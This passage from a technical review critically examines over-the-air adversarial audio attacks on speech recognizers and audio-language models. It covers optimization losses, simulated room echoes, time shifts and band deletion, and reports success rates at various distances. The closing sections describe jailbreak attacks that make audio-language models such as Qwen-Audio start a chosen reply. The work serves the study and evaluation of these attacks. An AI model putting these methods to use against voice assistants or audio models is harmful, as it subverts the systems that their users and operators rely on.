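with $\beta=0.05$ and $\gamma=500$. A quieter version of the attack adds two more terms, one that makes the perturbation resemble a harmless sound such as music and one that keeps it small. It then sets the smallest values to zero, so that parts of the recording stay unaltered.

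### Results with a clear path

The test used nine music clips and eleven speech clips, each with its own command, from "restart" to "clear all appointments on calendar". Chen and colleagues allowed at most one target character for every five frames, because success fell when the text was denser. The main test site was a 7 m by 11 m office.

| Distance | Phase one only | Both phases | Both phases, quieter version |
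|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 m | about 60% | 100% | over 90% |
| 3 m | 0% | 100% | over 90% |
| 5 m | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 8 m | 0% | 50% | 5% |

At 6 m the version with both phases succeeded in 90% of plays, though the paper gives 95% elsewhere. All of the success beyond 2 m is due to the second phase. Greater distortion is unlikely to explain the longer range, because the files from phase one alone differed from the originals at least as much, on average, as those from both phases, by the paper's sound-quality measure.

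Chen and colleagues credit the domain classifier for the improvement, but their comparison adds the classifier and the noise term together. When they tuned the weights, success at 3 m approached 100% as $\gamma$ rose to 500 or 1,000, so the noise term may well account for much of the improvement. They varied $\beta$ between 0.005 and 0.5 but don't report a run without the classifier. Yakura and Sakuma had already found that adding noise during optimization made a large difference.

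The averages also don't show how success varied across files. At 8 m, DeepSpeech got about 80% of characters right. If errors were independent, it would transcribe a 13-character phrase perfectly only $0.8^{13}\approx 5\%$ of the time, yet half the plays succeeded. Errors must have clustered in some plays, perhaps because some files nearly always worked and others nearly always failed.

Metamorph did less well in the only independent rerun among these sources. In *Towards Robust Speech-to-Text Adversarial Attack*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2021) counted how many consecutive playbacks each attack survived on DeepSpeech. Metamorph survived one, Yakura and Sakuma's attack survived three, and the new attack proposed in the paper survived four. Esmaeilpour and colleagues don't describe the room or the distance, and their formula for Metamorph has no domain classifier, so they may have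 reproduced only its first phase.

### Results without a clear path

Chen and colleagues tested another 20 positions with a wall or a wooden partition between the loudspeaker and the phone, and the loudspeaker pointed at the obstacle. They report an average success rate of 85.5% in most of these settings. *Poster* (Chen, Shangguan and colleagues, 2020), a short companion to the paper, describes the same figure as the average over 11 of the 20 positions.

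The success rates on the paper's floor plan don't fit that description. The eleven best positions average 94%. The 85.5% figure exactly matches the average of the best sixteen, which excludes the four worst (45%, 43%, 25% and 18%). The average over all 20 positions is 75%.

That is still a high rate for an obstructed path. The attack worked well at positions in the corridor outside the office and worst in a corner where walls, tables and monitors produced strong reflections. The quieter version averaged only 6% over the same positions and failed completely at 11 of them.

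### Were the phones, positions and room new?

The test phones were almost certainly not used to record the four collections, because the papers that describe the collections date from 2000 to 2013, before any of those phones went on sale. *A Binaural Room Impulse Response Database for the Evaluation of Dereverberation Algorithms* (Jeub, Schäfer and Vary, 2009) describes one of the collections, which was recorded with microphones in a dummy head.

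With both phases at 5 m, the attack worked nearly every time on the iPhone, the Samsung and an HTC phone, but only about 65% of the time on a Google Nexus 5X, the cheapest of the four. The table's 100% for 5 m therefore can't be an average over all four phones. The compensation for equipment worked for three new microphones and partly for a fourth. All the tests used the same loudspeaker, but this matters less because the attacker can usually choose the loudspeaker.

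Later work on speaker verification, where a system checks who is talking, has also dealt with the effects of equipment. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, simulated the whole playback process with a neural network, which raised the success rate of attacks by an average of 17.8 percentage points. Their dataset covers three playback devices and three recording devices.

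The positions were also new, and those beyond 3 m were farther than any distance in the measured set. Chen and colleagues tested 29 positions, 20 of which had no clear path. The other nine match the nine distances from 0.5 to 8 m, so each distance was probably tested at only one position. Another position at the same distance could have given a different rate.

A test with a moving phone is better evidence of whether the attack works at different positions. A researcher carried the phone toward and away from the loudspeaker at up to 1.5 m per second, and the attack with both phases still worked nearly every time. At top speed, the phone moves 17 cm in about a tenth of a second, and a shift of 17 cm was enough to turn a notch into a peak in the single-echo example. The perturbation therefore had to work while the RIR was changing.

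It is less certain that the office was an unseen room. Chen and colleagues didn't use it to compute the gradients, but they chose $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the weights for the quieter version by measuring success at 3 m, and they don't name the room where they measured it. If it was the same office, it wasn't strictly unseen. The effect is probably small, because they set a few weights for all files at once, whereas Yakura and Sakuma picked each file by its performance in the test room.

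Even if the office counts as unseen, it is only one room. The success rates come from thousands of plays there, but they don't show how much the rate would vary between offices, or whether a room with longer reverberation would cut the 6 m range to 2 m.

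## Ettenhofer and colleagues (2023): success in simulation and failure in an office

Chen and colleagues concluded that a perturbation can depend on peculiarities of the 370 channels used to compute it. Ettenhofer and colleagues tried to prevent this by generating new RIRs at every step. Their 2023 attack on a recognizer built with SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit, often worked in simulated rooms. In a real office it almost always failed, even with the loudspeaker 50 cm from the microphone.

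### A neural network that generates RIRs

Optimizing each perturbation requires at least 40,000 RIRs. These come from the neural network in *FAST-RIR* (Ratnarajah, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which was trained to imitate a slower program. The network takes the same ten numbers as input as Imperio's simulator and outputs an RIR of 4,096 samples, or 256 ms.

The slower program models sound scattered by rough surfaces as well as the mirror-like reflections of the image-source method. Ratnarajah and colleagues used it to compute 75,000 RIRs, then trained their generator to minimize

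$$L_G=L_{\text{GAN}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{MSE}}+\lambda_2 L_{T60}$$

The first term comes from a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated RIRs from simulated ones, and it falls as the discriminator gets worse at this. The second term compares each generated RIR with the simulated one sample by sample, and the third penalizes errors in T60. In tests, the T60 was off by about 0.02 seconds on average.

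By their timings, the network can generate 40,000 RIRs on a GPU in about two seconds in large batches, or in under a minute one at a time. On a CPU, the image-source method would take about 100 minutes and the slower program about two weeks.

The generated RIRs are accurate enough to help train recognizers for real rooms, though training a recognizer requires less accuracy than computing an attack. Ratnarajah and colleagues trained Kaldi on meeting speech from headsets and tested it on recordings from a distant microphone. The WER was 64.2% without added echoes, 56.1% when they added echoes with the image-source method and 53.0% when they used FAST-RIR.

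The network was also trained on a narrow range of rooms, 8 to 11 m long and 6 to 8 m wide, with a T60 of 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. The smallest has a floor area of 48 m², while Ettenhofer and colleagues describe their office as smaller than the 31 m² office used for Imperio. They link to the published network and mention no retraining, so it had probably never been trained on a room as small as theirs. They don't report which room sizes they requested from it.

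Newer generators take other kinds of input. *Room Impulse Response Generation Conditioned on Acoustic Parameters* (Arellano, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the room's geometry with measures of how the room sounds, such as its T60 and the strength of the direct sound relative to the echoes. *PromptReverb* (Vosoughi, Zang and colleagues, 2025) generates RIRs from a written description, with a mean T60 error of 8.8%. *Gencho* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a recording of speech in the room. These researchers designed their systems for uses such as virtual reality and audio production.

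### One loss from start to finish

Qin and colleagues first searched for a perturbation that worked and then improved it in stages. Ettenhofer and colleagues instead minimize a single loss throughout, which in this report's notation is roughly

$$\min_\delta\;\ell\big(f(\text{shift}((x+\delta+w)*h)),\,t\big)+\alpha\beta\,p(\delta)$$

Here $w$ is Gaussian noise, $h$ is a newly generated RIR, and the shift delays the audio by a random amount. Ettenhofer and colleagues add the noise before applying the RIR, whereas Yakura and Sakuma added theirs afterwards. The penalty $p(\delta)$ is the size of the perturbation in the "robust" attack. In the "combined" attack, it is how far the perturbation rises above the masking threshold. The factor $\beta$ adjusts for the length of the recording.

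The weight $\alpha$ controls how hard the optimizer tries to make the perturbation quiet. It rises by 10% after 15 successful steps in a row and falls after 100 failures in a row. This rule can push a perturbation close to failure. If one succeeds in 60% of steps, and the steps are independent, the expected number of such runs in 5,000 steps is about

$$5000\times0.4\times0.6^{15}\approx0.9$$

so $\alpha$ can still rise when 40% of steps fail. A run of 100 failures would practically never happen at that rate. At the end, the algorithm looks at the versions that worked in most of their eight simulated rooms and keeps the least perceptible one.

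### How well it worked in simulation

Ettenhofer and colleagues used 50 LibriSpeech recordings and four target sentences, from "please open the door" to an eight-word sentence about changing opportunities. They passed each adversarial example through ten random simulated distortions. The mean word error rate was 36.54% for the robust attack and 26.44% for the combined one. Two versions computed without room impulse responses, one of which used masking, had a word error rate of 100%.

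The averages for the attacks with RIRs understate how well the finished perturbations did, because they include recordings for which the optimizer never found a working perturbation. For "please open the door", it succeeded with 49 of the 50 recordings, and these had a WER of 10.67%. Counting the missing one as 100% gives

$$\frac{49\times10.67+100}{50}=12.46\%$$

which is exactly the WER reported for all 50. If the same rule holds for the other sentences, the robust attack's results break down like this:

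| Target sentence | Successful optimizations | Simulated WER, all 50 | Simulated WER, successful only | Office WER at 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please open the door" | 49 | 12.46% | 10.7% | 95.03% |
| "It is manifest that man is now subject" | 27 | 50.04% | 7.5% | 95.97% |
| "But the bear maintained the seat it had taken" | 43 | 23.20% | 10.7% | 91.91% |
| "Their assumed character changed with their changing opportunities" | 24 | 60.44% | 17.6% | 98.23% |

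Across all 143 successful optimizations, the simulated WER was about 11%. The same calculation gives about 4% for the combined attack. So the main difficulty in simulation was finding a perturbation at all. Ettenhofer and colleagues write that longer sentences were harder, but optimization succeeded much more often for the sentence about the bear than for the shorter one that begins "it is manifest", so the choice of words must matter too.

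Loudness may explain part of the combined attack's advantage. Its mean SNR was 3.60 dB, compared with 15.64 dB for the robust attack, so its perturbations had 16 times as much power relative to the speech. Ettenhofer and colleagues write in their abstract that masking improves the SNR but raises the WER. In simulation, however, the combined attack had a lower SNR and a lower WER than the robust attack.

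### Half a metre apart in an office

Ettenhofer and colleagues ran the real-world test in a small, fairly quiet office, with a portable loudspeaker and a studio-style microphone on a desk. They played each file ten times. At 50 cm, the WER was 94.80% for the robust attack and 97.40% for the combined attack, and no playback produced the exact target.

The table with these figures seems to have two labels swapped. It lists 94.80% for the attack with masking but no RIRs, and 99.95% for the robust attack, which its caption calls the worst of the four. But the text gives 94.80% and 97.40% for the two attacks that used RIRs, and two later tables list 94.80% for the robust attack.

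The results for individual sentences also fit this correction. Weighting the four office WERs by the robust attack's counts of successful optimizations gives 94.81%, while weighting them by the masking-only attack's counts gives 95.19%. The match suggests that the office average covers only files for which optimization succeeded. If so, the WER for the same 143 files rose from about 11% in simulation to about 95% in the office, over about 1,430 plays.

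Even the few correct words are weak evidence of success. The plain attack, computed without RIRs or masking, had a WER of 98.96%, and Ettenhofer and colleagues attribute its few correct words to original sentences that happened to share words with the target. The sentence about the bear had the lowest office WER, and it contains common words such as "the", "it" and "had". Ettenhofer and colleagues did notice single target words more often with the attacks that used RIRs, but the robust attack's WER rose to 97.64% at 2 m and 99.04% at 3 m, about the same as for the plain attack at 50 cm.

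### Why the office was so much harder

Yakura and Sakuma's files, and those from Metamorph's first phase, worked every time at 50 cm. Loudness doesn't explain the difference, because the SNRs were similar. Yakura and Sakuma's two files for "open the door" had SNRs of 13.4 and 5.3 dB, while Ettenhofer and colleagues' files for "please open the door" averaged 14.8 dB for the robust attack and 5.4 dB for the combined one.

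Ettenhofer and colleagues suggest that their attack may have failed in the office because FAST-RIR models only the room and not the equipment, whereas both earlier attacks used measured RIRs. They didn't test this, for example by adding a filter that imitates a loudspeaker. Imperio also simulated only rooms, yet it produced some perfect transcriptions at about 3 m, so leaving out the equipment doesn't always make an attack fail. The recognizer could be another cause, because both attacks that worked at 50 cm targeted DeepSpeech.

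The office probably didn't have stronger echoes than the simulated rooms. In rooms like those in FAST-RIR's training set, two random positions are typically about 4 m apart. At that distance, with a T60 of 0.45 seconds, the echoes would have roughly ten times the energy of the direct sound. In an office of 50 m³ with the same T60, the echoes at 50 cm would have about 70% of the direct sound's energy, according to a textbook formula.

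The short distance may itself have been rare in training, though. Fewer than one in 200 random pairs of positions in those training rooms would be within 50 cm of each other. If Ettenhofer and colleagues chose positions at random in similar rooms, the training hardly ever included the arrangement they tested. A perturbation that works with heavy echoes won't necessarily work with light ones, because it may rely on the echoes to shape the spectrum.

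### What happens with a fixed pool of RIRs

In simulation, as described earlier, new RIRs produced "please open the door" exactly far more often than fixed pools did. The WERs follow much the same pattern, and Ettenhofer and colleagues also played the files in the office:

| RIRs used in optimization | Simulated WER | Office WER |
|---|---|---|
| New at every step | 10.67% | 94.80% |
| 128, each from a different room | 47.80% | 99.55% |
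| 128, all from one room | 48.62% | 99.85% |
| 32, each from a different room | 82.41% | 100% |
| 32, all from one room | 87.15% | 100% |

(The 94.80% appears to be the average over all four sentences. The figure for this sentence alone is 95.03%.)

The natural explanation is overfitting to the exact echoes in the pool. If the pooled runs drew one RIR per step, as the paper says, each RIR in the small pool came up about 156 times in 5,000 steps and each RIR in the large one about 39 times. The version with new RIRs used each of its 40,000 only once, so the loss could stay low only if the perturbation worked for most of them.

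The rule for $\alpha$ probably makes the overfitting worse. A perturbation that has adapted to 32 RIRs will often succeed 15 times in a row. Each such streak raises $\alpha$ and pushes the optimizer toward a quieter perturbation, even if the current one would fail in most other rooms. The files from small pools may therefore have been quieter as well as more specialized, but Ettenhofer and colleagues don't report their SNRs.

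New training data also worked better than a fixed set in a different task, separating the voices of two people talking at once. In *Fast Random Approximation of Multi-channel Room Impulse Response*, Luo and Gu (2023) trained networks on either a fixed collection built from 100,000 simulated RIRs or examples generated during training, then tested them on real measured RIRs. Generating new examples improved the separation in all nine comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.4 dB. But the fixed collection also reused the same speech and noise, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the RIRs.

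By WER, too, the single-room pools did almost as well in simulation as the varied ones. Their WER was 0.8 points worse with 128 RIRs and 4.7 points worse with 32, but with 50 recordings, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The properties of the room may still matter. With so few RIRs, overfitting to individual echoes causes most of the errors and could hide a smaller number caused by using the wrong room. Generating unlimited new RIRs from one room would separate the two effects, but Ettenhofer and colleagues used only fixed pools for this comparison.

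The office results can't settle the question either. The pools rank in roughly the same order as in simulation, but they barely differ, with WERs between 99.55% and 100% for all four. New RIRs improved it by only about five points. They removed most of the overfitting within the simulator but didn't make the attack work in the office.

### Matching the reverberation time

The one change that did help in the office was to narrow the range of T60. Ettenhofer and colleagues hadn't measured the office's reverberation time. Instead, they divided the possible range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds into overlapping parts, recomputed the attack for "please open the door" and played the results. They then divided the better part again:

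| Simulated T60 | Office WER |
|---|---|
| 0.2–0.5 s | 81.39% |
| 0.4–0.8 s | 95.03% |
| 0.2–0.3 s | 86.65% |
| 0.3–0.4 s | 77.97% |
| 0.4–0.5 s | 74.82% |

With the last range, 8.40% of plays produced the exact sentence. No other version of the attack produced it in the office. If the test included all 50 recordings, this is 42 of 500 plays. Two recordings worked in all ten of their plays, so the other 48 together succeeded in 22 of 480, or less than 5%. Protopopov later cited the paper as an example of successful over-the-air attacks, which is true only of this version.

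The 20-point gain over 95.03% is probably real. If the WER varied between recordings with a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 6 points. The 3-point lead over the range from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds is too small to mean much. Ettenhofer and colleagues infer that the office's T60 was between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds, but the results fit a value somewhat below 0.4 about as well.

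The WER for 0.4 to 0.8 seconds also matches, to two decimals, the original attack's WER for this sentence at 50 cm. This could be a coincidence, or the original attack may have used that range. If it did, some of its failure came from optimizing over rooms whose T60 was too long.

Ettenhofer and colleagues chose the range by playing files in the office, so it was no longer an unseen room in this experiment. As with Yakura and Sakuma's files, selecting the best performer by its score in the test room may slightly inflate that score, but the need for access is more important. An attacker who couldn't play test files in the office would have needed another way to find its T60, because the attack had a 0% success rate with the wider ranges.

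### The conflict with Imperio

Imperio's main comparison gave the opposite result, as the generic attack had a lower average WER than the one adapted to the lab. Ettenhofer and colleagues point out the conflict and warn that the two experiments differ in almost everything, including the recognizer, the equipment and the room.

Differences in the recognizer or the equipment can't easily explain why the groups' results differ. Each group used the same recognizer and equipment on both sides of its comparison, so a difference in either would have to change the effect of matching, not just the overall success rate. For example, SpeechBrain's network might be more sensitive to long echoes than Kaldi's. That could make matching more useful against SpeechBrain, but it wouldn't make matching harmful against Kaldi.

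The rooms make the conflict harder to explain. Imperio's lab was larger than the office, and its loudspeaker and microphone were about 3 m apart. Echoes dominate at that distance, so the right T60 should have helped Imperio more than it helped an attack at 50 cm.

Ettenhofer and colleagues also note that their best office WER, 74.82%, is about the same as Imperio's 74.0% in an office. The similar figures don't mean that the two attacks were equally strong, because Schönherr and colleagues placed their loudspeaker up to 3.7 m from the microphone and didn't tune Imperio to that room.

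Sample size is a better explanation. Imperio's comparison used 60 examples of each version. With the standard deviation of 35 points assumed earlier, its gap of 12.6 points is only about two standard errors, and the two versions tied on full successes. Ettenhofer and colleagues used 50 recordings and found a gap of more than three standard errors, along with a rise in exact transcriptions from none to 8.40%. Their result is statistically stronger, though it comes from one sentence in one office.

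The two groups also tested different degrees of matching. Imperio's adapted range for T60 was 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, four times as wide as the range that worked best in the office. Ettenhofer and colleagues had mixed results with wide ranges, 81.39% for one and 95.03% for the other, even though both include the best range. Schönherr and colleagues also fixed their range in advance and got the ceiling height wrong, whereas Ettenhofer and colleagues tried several ranges and kept the best one. Both results could be right, because a close match may help considerably while a loose one may do little or, by chance, look harmful.

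Experiments on training recognizers support the idea that T60 matters. In *Scene-aware Far-field Automatic Speech Recognition*, Tang and Manocha (2021) collected 3,316 measured RIRs and used them to add echoes to the training speech for a Kaldi recognizer. They tested it on meetings recorded by a distant microphone. The WER was 47.7% with the whole collection, 46.5% with 166 RIRs spread evenly over T60, and 45.8% with 166 chosen to match the meeting rooms.

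Tang and Manocha estimated the rooms' reverberation times from the sound of the speech, so they didn't choose the RIRs by their effect on the WER. Matching improved on the even spread by only 0.7 points in their work, compared with 20 points in the office. A recognizer trained on many rooms can still handle a slightly unfamiliar one, but the same mismatch does much more harm to a perturbation that is already close to failure.

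## Attacks on newer models: Wav2Vec 2.0 and audio-language models

Ettenhofer and colleagues suspected that their attack failed in an office because they had simulated the room without the loudspeaker and microphone. In March 2026, Protopopov published an attack that simulates all three, though with a very simple model of the equipment. It targets Wav2Vec 2.0, a recognizer that Facebook's AI researchers released in 2020. DeepSpeech and Kaldi compute spectra with a fixed procedure, whereas the first layers of Wav2Vec 2.0 learn features from the raw samples. An attacker can backpropagate through those layers too, and the CTC loss works as it did against DeepSpeech.

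### Over 700 versions of a furnished room

Protopopov generated the RIRs with Pyroomacoustics, varying the positions of the walls, loudspeaker and microphone in a template to get more than 700 rooms. Each room was a box with a smaller box inside it to represent a sofa, and one wall absorbed sound like a curtain. Imperio's simulated rooms had no furniture, but they ranged from a closet to a hall. Protopopov's rooms probably varied less, because they shared a layout.

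Every step of the optimization adds up the loss over all of the rooms:

$$\min_\delta\;\sum_{r=1}^{N}\ell\Big(f\big(B(B(\text{shift}(x+\delta))*h_r)\big),\,t\Big)+\lambda\,p(\delta)$$

Here $B$ is a band-pass filter, and the shift delays the audio by a random amount. The penalty $p(\delta)$ measures how far the perturbation rises above the recording's masking threshold, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

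The inner filter represents the loudspeaker and the outer one represents the microphone. Filtering and convolution are both linear and time-invariant, so their order doesn't matter, and applying the same filter twice is equivalent to applying one filter with steeper edges.

The filter passes everything from 50 to 8,000 Hz. As with DeepSpeech, the input contains nothing above 8,000 Hz, so the filter mainly removes sound below 50 Hz. That is less than 1% of the available range, compared with the five eighths that Yakura and Sakuma's filter removed. Protopopov played the files through a JBL Go 3, a handheld loudspeaker. Loudspeakers of that size reproduce little below about 100 Hz, so the filter passes some low frequencies that the loudspeaker barely reproduces. It also passes all frequencies in its range equally, although Chen and colleagues had found that phone microphones pick up some frequencies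 better than others.

The optimizer starts with $\lambda=0$. Every ten iterations it checks all the rooms, and if Wav2Vec outputs the exact target in all of them, it raises $\lambda$ by a fixed amount. Since $0.999^{700}\approx0.5$, a perturbation would have to work in about 99.9% of such rooms to have an even chance of passing the check.

This thoroughness makes the optimization slow. Each iteration takes about 17 seconds, so the first hour covers only about 210. Late in a run, the loss in most rooms should already be close to zero, so most of the computation adds little to the gradient. Protopopov meant to continue until $\lambda$ reached 1, but the number of iterations needed grew roughly exponentially with $\lambda$, and he stopped before then. The playback tests compare files with $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=0.15$.

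### Why a delay of a few milliseconds matters

Protopopov included random delays because an attacker can't control where Wav2Vec's windows begin. The technique goes back at least to *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (Dörr, Markert and colleagues, 2020), which demonstrated the problem without a loudspeaker by adding silence to the start of a file.

Four files made with Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech each caused the model to output the target exactly. Putting up to 800 zeros in front of each file, a delay of at most 50 ms, raised the edit distance (the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to get the target) to as much as 30.

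DeepSpeech divides audio sampled at 16,000 samples per second into 50 frames per second, so its frames start 320 samples apart. A delay of 320 samples shifts the frames by one place without changing their contents, so the attack works again. After a delay of 160 samples (10 ms), each frame starts halfway between two of the old starting points. Ordinary speech changes little in 10 ms, and Dörr and colleagues found that such a delay altered the features of an unmodified recording less than those of an adversarial one. The optimizer adjusts every sample separately and uses only one division into frames, so the adversarial audio can depend on that division.

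Their remedy is to put $320-R$ zeros before the audio and $R$ zeros after it, with a new random $R$ from 1 to 320 at every step. The optimizer then discards the part of the gradient that falls on the zeros. This is EOT with delays in place of rooms, and it is a much easier problem because there are only 320 possible alignments. After $N$ steps, the expected number that the optimizer has used is

$$320\left(1-\left(\frac{319}{320}\right)^{N}\right)$$

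or 306 of the 320 after 1,000 steps. No attacker can cover the possible rooms so completely. With a four-second music clip and the target "open the door", 1,000 steps were enough for DeepSpeech to output the exact target at every delay. Of four speech files, three worked at every delay and the fourth was at most one character off.

Simulated rooms provide some of this variety without deliberate shifting, because an RIR includes the time sound takes to reach the microphone. At 16,000 samples per second, an extra 2.1 cm of distance delays the sound by one sample. But small rooms can't produce every alignment, since even a 3 m difference in distance is only about 140 samples, less than half the spacing between DeepSpeech's frames. Dörr and colleagues tested the effect of delay by adding silence to examples from Qin and colleagues' website. Lingvo's output stayed close to the target at all delays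 for the robust files without masking, but the masked files were more sensitive to the delay.

Dörr and colleagues also played and recorded each of their files 20 times in a furnished home, with the microphone 10 cm from the loudspeaker. For three of the files, random delays lowered the average edit distance from 28.0 to 17.6, from 35.3 to 29.6 and from 30.3 to 24.7. The fourth barely changed, from 19.2 to 18.9. The targets had 22 to 51 characters, so about half or more of each text was still wrong. However, DeepSpeech also made 15 to 24 character errors on the unaltered recordings in the same setup, so this is a poor test of the attack.

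### Removing one step at a time

To find out which steps helped, Protopopov computed eight files, each with a different set of steps, and played each of them ten times. A ThinkPad laptop recorded them with its built-in microphone. The phoneme error rate (PER) is calculated in the same way as WER, with speech sounds in place of words:

| Steps during optimization | $\lambda$ | Success rate | PER | WER | Hours to compute |
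|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0% | 13% | 44% | 1.0 |
| All | 0.15 | 40% | 3% | 9% | 11.5 |
| No filter | 0 | 0% | 20% | 45% | 1.4 |
| No filter | 0.15 | 20% | 6% | 20% | 8.2 |
| No time shifts | 0 | 0% | 55% | 83% | 0.5 |
| No time shifts | 0.15 | 10% | 10% | 24% | 5.0 |
| No rooms | 0 | 0% | 94% | 86% | 0.3 |
| No rooms | 0.15 | 0% | 91% | 87% | 1.1 |

Protopopov doesn't report the target text, the room or the distance. The target must have had at least seven words, though, because in the best version six of ten plays failed, each with at least one wrong word, yet the average WER was only 9%.

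The success rates depend heavily on this length. Seven words contain perhaps 28 phonemes. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all 28 right would be

$$0.97^{28}\approx43\%,\qquad 0.94^{28}\approx18\%,\qquad 0.90^{28}\approx5\%,\qquad 0.87^{28}\approx2\%$$

for PERs of 3%, 6%, 10% and 13%. The observed success rates were 40%, 20%, 10% and 0%. So the unmasked attack with all steps wasn't a complete failure, despite its success rate of 0%. Wav2Vec got most of the sounds right, and a shorter command might have come through intact.

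Removing the rooms raised the PER by far the most, to above 90% with or without masking. A lack of computing time can't explain this, because the masked version without rooms ran for 1.1 hours, slightly longer than the unmasked version with all steps, which had a PER of 13%. If each optimization step without rooms needed only one pass through Wav2Vec, the masked version without rooms also ran for many more optimization steps.

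Time shifts also mattered, especially in the unmasked files, where they lowered the PER from 55% to 13%. The filter's effect is doubtful. Without it, the PER rose from 13% to 20%, but the WER rose only from 44% to 45%. The masked version's success rate was twice as high with the filter, but removing the lowest 50 Hz seems unlikely to have caused that.

Ten plays per file are also too few to distinguish most of these success rates. If two files worked equally often, a gap as large as 40% versus 20% would appear by chance about 63% of the time. The probability is 30% for 40% versus 10%, and 9% for 40% versus 0%. These calculations cover only the variation between plays of the same file. With one file per version, the results don't show how much the success rates would change with another recording or target.

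### Did masking make the attack more robust?

The masked files did better in every version that included rooms, and Protopopov concluded that masking had substantially increased the attack's effectiveness. He had expected masking to weaken the attack, since it limits the perturbation.

Longer optimization is another possible explanation. Because $\lambda$ can rise only after the target appears in every room, a masked run presumably repeats the unmasked run and then continues. Counting all steps, the masked version ran 10.5 hours longer. The unmasked file was probably the first version to pass in all 700 rooms, so it may only just have worked in the hardest ones. Further iterations would tend to lower the recognition loss and give the file more margin, whether or not they also made it quieter.

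The PERs are consistent with this. Excluding the two files without rooms, the PERs from shortest to longest computing time are 55%, 13%, 20%, 10%, 6% and 3%, so errors fell with every increase in time except one. The trend holds even among the three masked files, which all have the same $\lambda$, so computing time may also explain part of the apparent benefit of the filter and the time shifts. The two explanations overlap here, because a distortion can help by making the check harder to pass, which keeps the optimizer running longer.

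There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that masking itself lowered the loss in the simulated rooms. Let $L(\delta)$ be the recognition loss summed over those rooms, $\delta_0$ the perturbation that minimizes it, and $\delta_\lambda$ the one that minimizes $L(\delta)+\lambda p(\delta)$. By definition,

$$L(\delta_0)\le L(\delta_\lambda)$$

If both runs had reached their minimum, the masked perturbation could not have done better than the unmasked one in the simulated rooms, so any advantage there would have to come from stopping the unmasked run early. Masking could still help in a real room, for example by moving the perturbation into the loud parts of the recording, where background noise is less likely to cover it.

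Earlier attacks don't support that possibility. Masking lowered the success rate in Qin and colleagues' simulated rooms despite the extra optimization, and the masked attack did slightly worse in Ettenhofer and colleagues' office. A fairer test would continue the unmasked run for the same 11.5 hours and compare files of equal loudness. Protopopov doesn't report such a run or the SNRs. He writes that listeners could still hear the masked perturbations as noise.

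By the stopping rule, the unmasked file should have worked in all of the simulated rooms, yet it never produced the exact target in ten plays in a real room. The perturbation may have overfit the fixed set of simulated rooms, or the simulation may have differed too much from the real room and equipment.

### Averaging over rooms against audio-language models

An audio-language model takes speech as input and generates a reply, often without transcribing the speech first. The attacker therefore chooses an opening for the reply, and the loss measures how unlikely the model is to produce that opening. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025, a different group from Metamorph's) combined this loss with EOT by averaging it over five RIRs at each step.

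The optimizer draws these RIRs at random from a larger set. The paper describes both simulation and measurement as ways to obtain RIRs, but doesn't identify the source of the ones it used. It is unclear whether the RIRs included the equipment's response, or whether the test room was unseen during optimization.

All the playback tests took place in one room, 10 m long, 4 m wide and 3.5 m high, with an air conditioner, a ticking clock, and voices and traffic outside. A Xiaodu X9 Pro smart speaker played the attack audio and an iPhone 15 Plus recorded it. In one arrangement, the attack audio played alone, 2 m from the phone. In two others, it followed a user's speech from a second loudspeaker. Both loudspeakers were then 1 m from the phone, either on opposite sides of it or on the same side at an angle of 60 degrees.

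The main tests used Qwen-Audio, an open model that Alibaba released in 2023. With two loudspeakers, attacks optimized without room impulse responses (RIRs) never worked. Attacks optimized with RIRs worked in 100% of test cases when the loudspeakers were on opposite sides and 70% when they were on the same side. When the attack audio played alone at 2 m, it worked in 88% of cases with RIRs and far fewer without.

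These percentages count a case as successful if any of ten trials worked. By the stricter measure, the share of all trials that worked, the 100% becomes 70%. Chen, Song and colleagues also tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 at three distances, with the loudspeakers on opposite sides. The averages over the eight models are:

| Distance | Share of trials that worked | Cases with at least one success in ten trials |
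|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 78% | 99% |
| 2 m | 60% | 81% |
| 3 m | 37% | 60% |

If each trial had an independent 37% chance of success, about 99% of cases would succeed at least once in ten trials, compared with the 60% at 3 m. Some cases must therefore have failed in every trial while others usually worked. This would make sense if the ten trials were ten replies to a single recording, since these models choose their words partly at random. The paper doesn't specify whether the audio was played again for each trial.

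The figures for individual models are unusually regular. In six of the eight, the success rate falls by exactly 16 percentage points between 1 and 2 m and by exactly 24 between 2 and 3 m. All 24 success rates are even whole percentages, although ten trials of each of the paper's 50 test cases would allow steps of 0.2 points. The paper doesn't explain this regularity. The decline with distance is plausible and agrees with Metamorph's results, but the differences between models deserve little weight until someone repeats the measurements.

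Chen, Song and colleagues argue that a larger perturbation isn't enough against these models, because the attack without RIRs failed in the two-loudspeaker tests even with no limit on loudness. But optimization without a simulated room doesn't reward extra loudness once the attack works on the file. The test therefore shows only that allowing a louder perturbation doesn't make an attack robust. Testing whether loudness itself helps would have required comparing files with equally strong perturbations.

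### Playback without simulated rooms

Another attack on an audio-language model worked over the air without using any RIRs. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) targeted Qwen2-Audio, Alibaba's 2024 successor to Qwen-Audio. The attack sound is four seconds of optimized noise played by itself, so it doesn't have to override anyone's speech.

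During optimization they used random time shifts, added noise, and a technique called SpecAugment, which deletes randomly chosen frequency bands. They played the results from a Chromebook, recorded them with an iPhone 15, and had the model generate ten replies:

| Distortions during optimization | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Time shifts | 0% |
| Time shifts and noise | 0% |
| Time shifts and deleted bands | 70% |
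| All three | 100% |

Deleting bands may work because it resembles the notches that a reflection cuts into the spectrum, as in the single-echo example. Because different bands are deleted at every step, the optimizer has to spread the attack across the spectrum, so a notch at any one frequency does less harm. The same training should help with a loudspeaker that reproduces some frequencies badly. Deleting bands doesn't imitate the long tail of echoes.

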